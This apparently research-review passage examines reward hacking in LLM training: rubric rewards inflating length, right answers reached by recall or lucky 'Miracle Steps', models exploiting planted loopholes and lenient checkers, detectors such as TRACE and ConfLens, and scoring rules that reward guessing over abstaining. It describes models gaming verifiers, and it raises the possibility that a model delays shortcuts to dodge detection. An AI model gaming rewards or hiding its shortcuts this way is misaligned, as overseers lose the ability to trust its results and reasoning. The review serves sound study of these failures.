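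The likely cause is what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

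A rough calculation shows why long answers can score higher. The sample has about 26 criteria per prompt, so an average criterion carries nearly 4% of the weight. The criteria that check whether statements are true together carry 3.6%. Suppose each claim in an answer is 95% likely to be true, and a single false claim loses the whole 3.6%, so that further false claims lose nothing more. An answer with 10 claims then has a 60% chance of containing no errors, and one with 40 claims has a 13% chance. The 30 extra claims therefore lower the expected score by 0.47 × 3.6%, or 1.7%. Adding them still raises the expected score overall if they have more than a 44% chance of meeting one more average criterion.

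The measurements fit this account, though they are only correlations. When answers to a prompt met more "include" criteria, they contained more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed, so the model made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

Adding up the criteria creates a related problem, because easy points can make up for a missed decision. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the answer got the key decision right and stated it clearly. When told only "My baby has a fever", the model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one that the advice to seek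 care should not be buried. Cutting answers by 42% did not change the second score, so length was not the whole problem.

### Where rubric training helps

The medical results are among the worst, and rubric training does much better elsewhere. In the same paper, two judges that saw no rubric compared creative and practical writing from the original model and from one trained on writing rubrics. The original won none of the comparisons with one judge and 1.4% with the other. Training on science rubrics also raised accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions with known answers, so those gains can't come from a lenient judge. Accuracy rose from 41.1% to 44.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 42.9% to 49.8% for one twice the size.

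For the smaller model, reinforcement learning with the rubrics averaged 45.6 over seven benchmarks, while ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric collection averaged 45.0. A sceptic could take this small gap to mean that the rubrics may be more useful for writing good examples than for giving rewards. But fine-tuning lowered the GPQA score to 36.0%, so reinforcement learning did add something that fine-tuning did not.

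### Splitting criteria and protecting the essential ones

An obvious fix for a criterion that requires both A and B is to split it in two. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *RubricArmor* while testing rubrics before training. One model writes bad answers that would earn full marks, and another revises the rubric until it catches them. In their simplest example, a rubric that checked only the name of France's capital gave full marks to an answer that placed Paris in Asia. The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, versus 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one go.

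Splitting a criterion that requires both A and B makes the judge's work easier, but an answer with only A then legitimately earns half the points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead joins criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if all its criteria are met. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Because the judge gives one verdict per group, each group becomes a long compound criterion, the kind that judges in the Scale AI study most often got wrong.

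Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, check criteria separately but make the reward depend on the essential ones. Their method, RLR³, trains models to answer questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a number or a time, a language model extracts the value from the answer and an ordinary program compares it with the reference. The extracting model isn't given the reference, so it can't copy it. For other criteria, a judge model gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, so they can't solve the question themselves and credit the answer with their solution.

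RLR³ gives zero reward if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Suppose an essential criterion has a weight of 0.5 and five additional criteria have 0.1 each. With a plain sum, an answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 0.5, the same as one that meets only the five additional criteria. RLR³ still gives the first answer 0.5 but gives the second zero.

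The team trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three collections of questions. Before training, it averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks.

| Training questions | Reward for the final answer only | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are consistent but small, and each figure is for the saved version that did best on the benchmarks. The comparison also leaves open how much better RLR³ is than an ordinary rubric. An audit of the scorer is more informative on that point. The team wrote 1,000 faulty answers, 250 of each kind, and counted how often criteria received false credit. These are the results for the three kinds that caused most trouble:

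| Scorer | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| With the image visible | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| With reference values visible | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Without the checking program | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four versions were about 95% accurate on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested only on ordinary answers would have seen no reason to prefer one version. Even the best version gave false credit to 18% of the answers designed to fool it, and training would reward a policy that found such answers.

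RLR³ also relies on questions with definite values to check. These made up about 61% of the criteria in its scorer's training data, but medical conversations offer far fewer. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests leaving a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each update, which can be done with any rubric. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science rubrics, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score a stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when every criterion counted.

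## Correct final answers reached by invalid methods

A scorer that checks only the final answer gives no credit for padded steps or half-met criteria, but it gives full credit for a lucky answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to find a point's starting position from its position after six rounds of the same moves. The model undid two rounds and labelled the result as if it had undone all six. Two rounds of these moves happen to return any point to its starting position, so the answer was correct.

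That was an accident, but models also reach correct answers by recalling, guessing or searching for them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, a team at Alibaba measured how often this happens on science problems.

### When a shortcut counts as a hack

The team calls a solution hacked if it meets three conditions. Its final answer is correct, it takes a shortcut at an essential step instead of using the reasoning the problem is meant to test, and its argument doesn't establish the answer. For example, it might show only that a guess fits some of the problem's conditions. An unusual method doesn't count as a hack if it still uses the skill being tested.

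In one physics problem, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. It got stuck on the tension, wrote that it would "recall known fact", answered that the shape was a parabola and added two lines of justification. The answer was correct, but the model never derived it.

The paper's main mathematics example is less convincing. A model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the number's sixth root (about 200,162), tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied sets of primes until one product matched. The team counts this as a hack because the model used a local search instead of the expected number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so finding primes with the right product proved the answer correct.

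The team replies to this kind of objection that whether a technique is a hack depends on its role. Trying candidates is legitimate if it is an accepted method for the problem and the check is conclusive. In one solution that the team counts as a hack, a model asked to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it fitted. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. A solution to a similar problem was not a hack by the team's standard. It first derived an equation linking the two unknown masses, then tried iron and used the equation to exclude the alternatives.

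This distinction is sound but hard to apply. Benchmarks rarely state which skill a problem is meant to test, so the experts who labelled solutions had to infer it. Only one expert labelled each solution, so there is no measure of how often experts would agree. A firmer test is whether the reasoning establishes the answer, because that doesn't depend on what the problem's author had in mind. The reasoning does so in the prime search but not in the rope solution.

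### Accuracy without the hacked answers

The main corpus has 3,528 solutions by eleven models to problems from science and mathematics contests and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The team also collected 603 solutions to easy textbook problems. An automatic detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to the easy problems, 28.3% to the contest problems and 37.4% to the hardest ones.

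Part of this rise comes from the choice of models, since the two harder groups include weak ones such as GPT-4.1. With only the strongest version from each model family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. These rates are also shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, although a hack by definition has a correct answer. Measuring lucky credit requires the share of correct answers that were hacked.

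The team uses that share to calculate derivation-adjusted accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and not hacked:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers that were hacked).

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, and the detector flagged 21.0% of those answers. Its adjusted accuracy is therefore 48.1% × 0.79 = 38.0%.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged as hacked | Adjusted accuracy |
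|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy of the eleven models but only the third-highest adjusted accuracy, behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's low rate of flagged solutions is partly due to the voting rules. The detector flags a solution when at least two of three judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) vote to flag it. No model judges its own work, so both of the other judges had to agree to flag a Gemini solution.

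Other work also finds few lucky answers on easier problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500 but common when a model only had to pick the better of two responses, where random guessing is right half the time.

### How far to trust the detector

The detector's labels matched the experts' on 75.4% of 300 solutions. It missed 40 of the 103 expert-confirmed hacks (39%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%). Because misses outnumbered false alarms, the team treats all its reported rates as lower bounds.

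That doesn't follow for every model, since the balance depends on how common hacks are. Suppose a fraction h of solutions are hacked. A detector with these error rates would flag

0.61h + 0.17(1 − h)

of them. If h is 10%, it would flag about 21%, more than twice the true rate. It undercounts only when more than about 30% of solutions are hacked.

These error rates may not apply to the whole corpus, because the team filled the expert sample with solutions that an earlier detector had flagged. When the team corrected that detector's results for the sampling, the estimates for the three strongest models at the time rose in every subject, for instance from 31% to about 37% in mathematics. An overall undercount on hard problems is therefore plausible, though the 11.0% for Kimi-K3 could still be too high.

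The detector also has trouble with false claims of thoroughness. One solution claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An earlier version of the detector accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867. A judge that reads only the text may reward a solution for looking like a derivation, much as judges using rubrics accept claims that an answer is complete.

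### Telling models not to take shortcuts

The team then tested whether models could solve the problems without shortcuts. Three models answered hard problems under an ordinary prompt and under four stricter instructions, all of which allowed them to abstain if they couldn't find a rigorous solution. Each row of the table covers 1,008 responses.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Hacked solutions | Adjusted accuracy | Abstentions |
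|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Avoid a list of shortcuts | 38.3% | 10.5% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Prove that the answer is necessary | 37.6% | 9.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Derive the answer unless search is the intended method | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Choose a method first, then mark key steps as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

The strictest instruction lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. Correct but hacked answers fell from 6.8% to 2.0% of all responses, which accounts for 4.8 of those points. The other 3.4 points came from answers that the detector had accepted as properly derived. Almost all of this second loss came from Claude Opus 4.7, whose adjusted accuracy fell from 41.2% to 33.0%. The other two models lost about a point or less.

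The team argues that if the models had been able to derive the hacked answers, blocking the shortcuts would have raised adjusted accuracy. Adjusted accuracy stayed flat on the hardest problems, which suggests that the models mostly could not derive those answers. On contest mathematics, asking for proof raised it from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could have derived some of the answers they had reached by shortcuts.

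A model that abstained may have been unable to solve the problem, or able to solve it but not to the standard the instruction required, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The fall from 22.3% to 6.9% also doesn't prove that models stopped using shortcuts. The team based the instructions and the detector on the same expert labels, so the instructions also showed models which features of a solution to hide. The fourth instruction in the table looks the most useful in practice, because it nearly halved the hack rate without lowering adjusted accuracy.

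### Whether training on final answers is to blame

Successive versions of the same models provide mixed evidence for the conjecture that reinforcement learning on final answers causes hacking. The team tested three model families on 289 problems, with one outside judge for each family.

| Family | Hacked solutions, oldest version to newest |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
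| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

Rates fell with every new version except Claude Opus 4.8. If the companies used more reinforcement learning on final answers each time, then under a simple version of the conjecture, rates should have risen. But the companies may also have penalised shortcuts or improved the models' ability to derive answers, so the cause can't be determined from the trend.

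The closest controlled experiment used logic puzzles instead of science problems. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explained which ones went east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models just listed the eastbound trains by name. The checker accepted these lists because they gave the right direction for every train in the puzzle.

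Strictly speaking, this is false credit, because a list of trains isn't a rule. The researchers exposed it by renaming the trains and running the check again, which a real rule still passes but a list of the old names fails.

They then trained the same model twice, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the gap between the scores before and after renaming began growing midway through training. With a checker that used renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero. This is direct evidence that a weak check can cause the behaviour, though it comes from one kind of puzzle. Among existing models, shortcuts also became more common on harder puzzles, rising from 40 in the ten easiest levels to 458 in the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini used none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

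There is also a good argument that rewarding answers usually favours sound reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with probability β. If a fraction p of attempts are sound, the average reward is

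μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

Sound attempts then score above the average by (1 − p)(α − β), and unsound ones score below it by p(α − β). For example, with p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average is 0.41. Sound attempts score 0.49 above it and unsound ones 0.21 below it, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

The result depends on α being greater than β, which is a reasonable assumption for most problems but can fail when a model has a reliable shortcut. If the model can recall the answer every time (β = 1) but its honest derivations succeed only 20% of the time (α = 0.2), the average score is 0.76. Honest attempts score 0.56 below that average, so training favours recall. Even when sound reasoning does better on average, a particular shortcut can still score above the average and become more common.

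### Jumps to an answer the model may already know

Mang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in a small model, Qwen3-4B, which they had trained by rewarding only correct answers. Four annotators studied its solutions to mathematics problems that had correct answers and sorted the unsound solutions into six types. Some solutions tested a few cases and assumed that the pattern always held. Others divided by a variable without checking that it wasn't zero. In a *Miracle Step*, the correct result suddenly appears after working that is wrong or makes no sense. For example, a solution may derive x = −827 from a wrong equation and give the correct value, x = 73, on the next line.

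To see whether the model already had access to such answers, the researchers made it answer without any working and kept its 64 most likely responses. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems across four benchmarks. On the AIME, one of the four, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

The figure was 83% for problems with Miracle Steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound solution. This is consistent with the model having seen the answers during its earlier training. But the annotators found only 21 Miracle Steps, so the difference may amount to about four cases. Rough estimation could also contribute. When the correct answer was 809, the model's candidates included 807, 808 and 810. Mang and colleagues accept that the link with memory is only a correlation.

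Larger models had the same problem to a lesser degree. The researchers chose 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. On these questions, annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. However, o4-mini often left out steps, which made its solutions hard to judge.

### A reward for sound solutions

To discourage these shortcuts, Mang and colleagues built a Rubric Reward Model. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric aimed at the six types of error. The team then trained a small model to score solutions against the rubrics, and that score divided by ten replaced the reward for a correct answer.

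On the 2024 AIME, the researchers gave each trained model 1,024 attempts at every problem. The share of problems with at least one correct solution based on sound reasoning rose from 26.7% with the answer reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. If correct answers with unsound reasoning also count, the shares are 57.9% and 83.9%, so the rubric reward improved correctness too. With the rubric reward, the two measures still differed by 21.3 points.

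With so many attempts, the figures for sound solutions are sensitive to rare mistakes by the judge, which was again Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a sample that people checked, the judge accepted 9 of the 304 solutions they considered unsound, or 3%. At that rate, if a model gets the right answer 50 times by unsound methods and the judge's mistakes are independent, there is a 78% chance that the judge accepts at least one of those solutions. The judge also rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that people considered sound, so its errors can lower the figures as well as raise them.

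Miracle Steps fell 71%, from 175 to 50, and unchecked conditions such as division by zero fell from 232 to 113. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to more detailed working. But these counts leave out unsound solutions that received full marks under the rubric. Training with the rubric would encourage those solutions most, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

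Rubric training also reduced unsound reasoning in the hand-checked sample, but by much less than it reduced Miracle Steps in the published count. People judged 38% of the answer-trained model's correct answers to be unsound, compared with 33% of the rubric-trained model's. The rubric-trained model answered more questions correctly too, so the number of sound solutions in the sample rose from 251 to 304.

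### Finding shortcuts without trusting the written reasoning

All these checks rely on what a model writes, which may not describe how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Measurements of its internal activity showed that it partly used memorised approximate sums, but when asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

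In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called TRACE. They cut a model's reasoning short at several points, make it answer immediately and measure the average reward at each point. A model that already has the answer from a shortcut earns the reward early, while the reward for a model that needs its reasoning rises only near the end. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept.

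The following numbers are invented to show the calculation, with straight lines between the points:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution that needs its reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Solution from a shortcut | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

TRACE flags a solution if its score is higher than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning. This requires no examples of cheating, but it assumes that the original model wasn't already using shortcuts.

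Wang and colleagues tested the method by planting loopholes in training. In one, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. When asked how many ways seven books could be arranged under certain conditions, a model trained this way wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, but 48 was the answer in the prompt. In another loophole, the checker accepted any negative number, and the model learned to put a minus sign in front of its result.

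TRACE found these shortcuts far more reliably than a large language model that read the reasoning. It could also help locate an unknown loophole. When the researchers grouped solutions by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, the model identified the loophole, which was that answers were hidden in the ID numbers.

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested TRACE against their own method, ConfLens, which measures how firmly a model has settled on an answer at each point, whether or not that answer would earn the reward. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B. F1 combines the share of shortcuts found with the share of flags that are correct, with a perfect score of 1.

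| Task and loophole | Model reading the text | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, hidden hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, faulty checker | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, open hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, hidden hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, faulty checker | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

TRACE did well on mathematics when training had taught the model to exploit a hidden hint or a faulty checker. It had little or no advantage when a model without that training was openly given the answer in the prompt. It was also slower than ConfLens, taking about 3.8 seconds on mathematics compared with 0.35, because it has to generate new answers at every cut.

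An early answer isn't always a sign of cheating, either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used a similar measure on 40 tasks with no planted loopholes. Rewarding correct answers made the written reasoning less important to the answer on 19 of them. On tasks where the reasoning ended up mattering little, models trained to answer directly did about as well or better. The reasoning wasn't needed on those tasks, so TRACE could flag ordinary skill as a shortcut. Yu and colleagues restored the reasoning's importance by adding a reward for it, without losing accuracy.

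TRACE also depends on the shortcut being quick. It should detect a model that recalls an answer and then writes a justification. It would probably miss the search for six primes, because the model didn't find the answer until the search was nearly over. Penalising high TRACE scores during training could make the method less useful, since a model might learn to delay the shortcut until the end of its reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect this but haven't tested it.

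### The choice between lucky and partial credit

Grading the reasoning can remove credit for lucky answers, but it usually reintroduces partial credit. The table shows this tradeoff for four attempts, using invented rubric scores.

| Attempt | Answer only | Rubric score | Answer and reasoning both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound derivation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer, recalled | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
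| Wrong answer, good start | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, padded working | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Mang and colleagues count it as an advantage of their Rubric Reward Model that its scores reward partly correct reasoning, because this gives the model being trained more to learn from. The example rubric they gave Gemini awards one of its ten points just for stating the goal and a strategy. Solutions grew longer during training. The researchers rule out padding because longer solutions were less likely to be correct and sound, but padding would still be a problem if longer solutions earned higher rubric scores without being better.

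Excluding the final answer from the reward can do more damage. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a half-billion-parameter model received rewards only for its reasoning process. Its solutions often contradicted themselves, even though individual steps looked plausible.

A proof may have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, using mathematicians' scores as the reference. During training, the verifier could itself earn full reward by luck, giving a flawed proof the right score while citing faults that weren't there. The researchers added a second check on whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

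The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess its own work, with a reward of

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

The model received partial credit for honesty. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the model correctly reported that it had failed and explained why, but nothing if it claimed success. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

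Requiring both a correct answer and sound reasoning, as in the table's last column, would remove both kinds of unearned credit if the judge were perfect, but current judges make mistakes. Of the correct answers that received a perfect score from the Rubric Reward Model, 17.6% had unsound reasoning. Such a strict rule also leaves a model with little to learn from on hard problems.

For some tasks, a better solution is to ask for a result that a shortcut can't produce. Helff and colleagues removed the incentive to list trains by testing the model's rule under different names, and they did this without reading any of the model's reasoning. For a science question with a single numerical answer, a developer could change the quantities and ask again. That would expose a memorised answer, but not one found by numerical search, because the model could repeat the search with the new quantities.

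## Factual tests that reward guessing

A question about a single fact, such as someone's birthday, gives a scorer no reasoning to check. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Researchers call confident falsehoods like these hallucinations.

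A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Both papers attribute the persistence of hallucinations partly to scoring. Most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The repair here is to score an abstention higher than an error. This adds partial credit, whereas in most of the earlier cases designers repaired the scorer by restricting partial credit.

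### Why a guess never scores worse

If only correct answers earn a point, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. For example, a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being a given person's birthday. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that guesses gets about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and it ranks above a model that always answers "I don't know".

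The general result requires only that each question has an accepted answer and a finite number of possible answers. Whatever the model believes, at least one answer must then have a nonzero chance of being accepted, so abstaining never earns the highest expected score. The same incentive applies to guesses inside worked solutions.

Scoring may explain why hallucinations last, but they begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that fits its text well will produce errors at least roughly twice as often as it misjudges whether a statement is valid. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training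 can teach it to abstain instead, but developers who judge models by accuracy have little reason to keep that change.

### What common benchmarks reward

To find out how common this scoring is, the team examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench. In SWE-bench, models write fixes for real software problems, and a wrong fix scores the same as an admission of uncertainty. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to users from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a hallucination.

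Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gets every question wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but developers report scores on several of them when they release models.

Accuracy can favour the less reliable model on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues compared OpenAI's o4-mini with its newer GPT-5-mini, first giving the models only the question, then also telling them to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

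| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than the newer model but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the preprint, reports a similar pattern from an earlier test. In that test, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, compared with 22% and 26% for the newer model.

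Telling both models to guess reversed the ranking. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell by 61.7 points, but its correct answers rose by only 5.8. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the new guesses were right, compared with 43% of its original answers. It had mostly been abstaining on questions it was likely to get wrong.

This doesn't show that accuracy-based tests caused o4-mini to guess. The two models differ in many other ways, and neither paper reports training the same model under two scoring rules. Human preferences may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their choices can learn this preference, and training with that reward model would then reward confidence even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

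### How large a penalty has to be

A long-established remedy is to subtract L points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L.

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile when p(1 + L) > L, which means

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L).

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold t at 50%, a penalty of 3 sets it at 75% and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

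Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and an error earns 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns these into 1, 0 and −L, where L = t/(1 − t). An abstention worth 0.75 therefore creates the same incentives as a penalty of 3 for errors, and both rules rank models in the same order.

For example, suppose two models take a 100-question test and each can answer 50 correctly without guessing. One abstains on the rest, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right, so it has 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones.

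| Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −60 | 50 |

The models tie at L = 0.25 because 10 of the 50 guesses are right, which is exactly the 20% threshold. The 10 lucky answers still earn full marks, but the penalties for the 40 wrong answers cancel those marks out.

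Guessing selectively is often the best strategy. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right on 10 of the unknown questions and a 10% chance on the other 40. If it guesses only on those 10, it will get 6 right and 4 wrong on average. At L = 1, its expected score is 52, higher than either model's in the table.

Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change how models rank. When given only the question, o4-mini gave 4.6 more correct answers per 100 questions than GPT-5-mini, but also 56 more wrong ones. GPT-5-mini would therefore rank higher if each wrong answer lost more than about 0.08 of the credit for a correct one.

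### Telling models the rule in advance

A model can't adjust to an undisclosed penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule alongside each question. They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

The experiment tested whether the scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers come from the difference between each model's published scores at penalties of 0 and 1.

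| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than correct ones, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the check raises every model's score. GPT-5's score, for instance, rises from 5 points per 100 questions to 28. A penalty can therefore make the check attractive to developers even if the models don't know about it, and for these models a penalty of a little over half a point is enough.

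The next table gives the scores per 100 questions when the prompt stated the rule.

| Model | L = 0, no check | L = 0, with check | L = 1, no check | L = 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

All four models scored higher at L = 1 when they were told about the penalty, even without the check. Grok 4 improved most, from 2 to 22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told that errors carried no penalty, which suggests that it had been withholding answers.

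When the rule was stated, the check helped at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the team used a different check. Abstaining has no benefit when errors aren't penalized, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points there come from that choice and don't show that abstaining can improve accuracy.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question. At a penalty of 9, a model needs more than nine correct answers for every wrong one to score above zero. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still gave too many answers that fell short of the stated threshold. The experiment changed only the instructions, so it remains unknown whether training with open rubrics would correct this overconfidence.

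### Penalties in human exams

Examiners penalised wrong answers long before anyone tested language models. Examples listed by Kalai and colleagues include India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. Candidates could usually read the rule in the instructions, as a model can with an open rubric.

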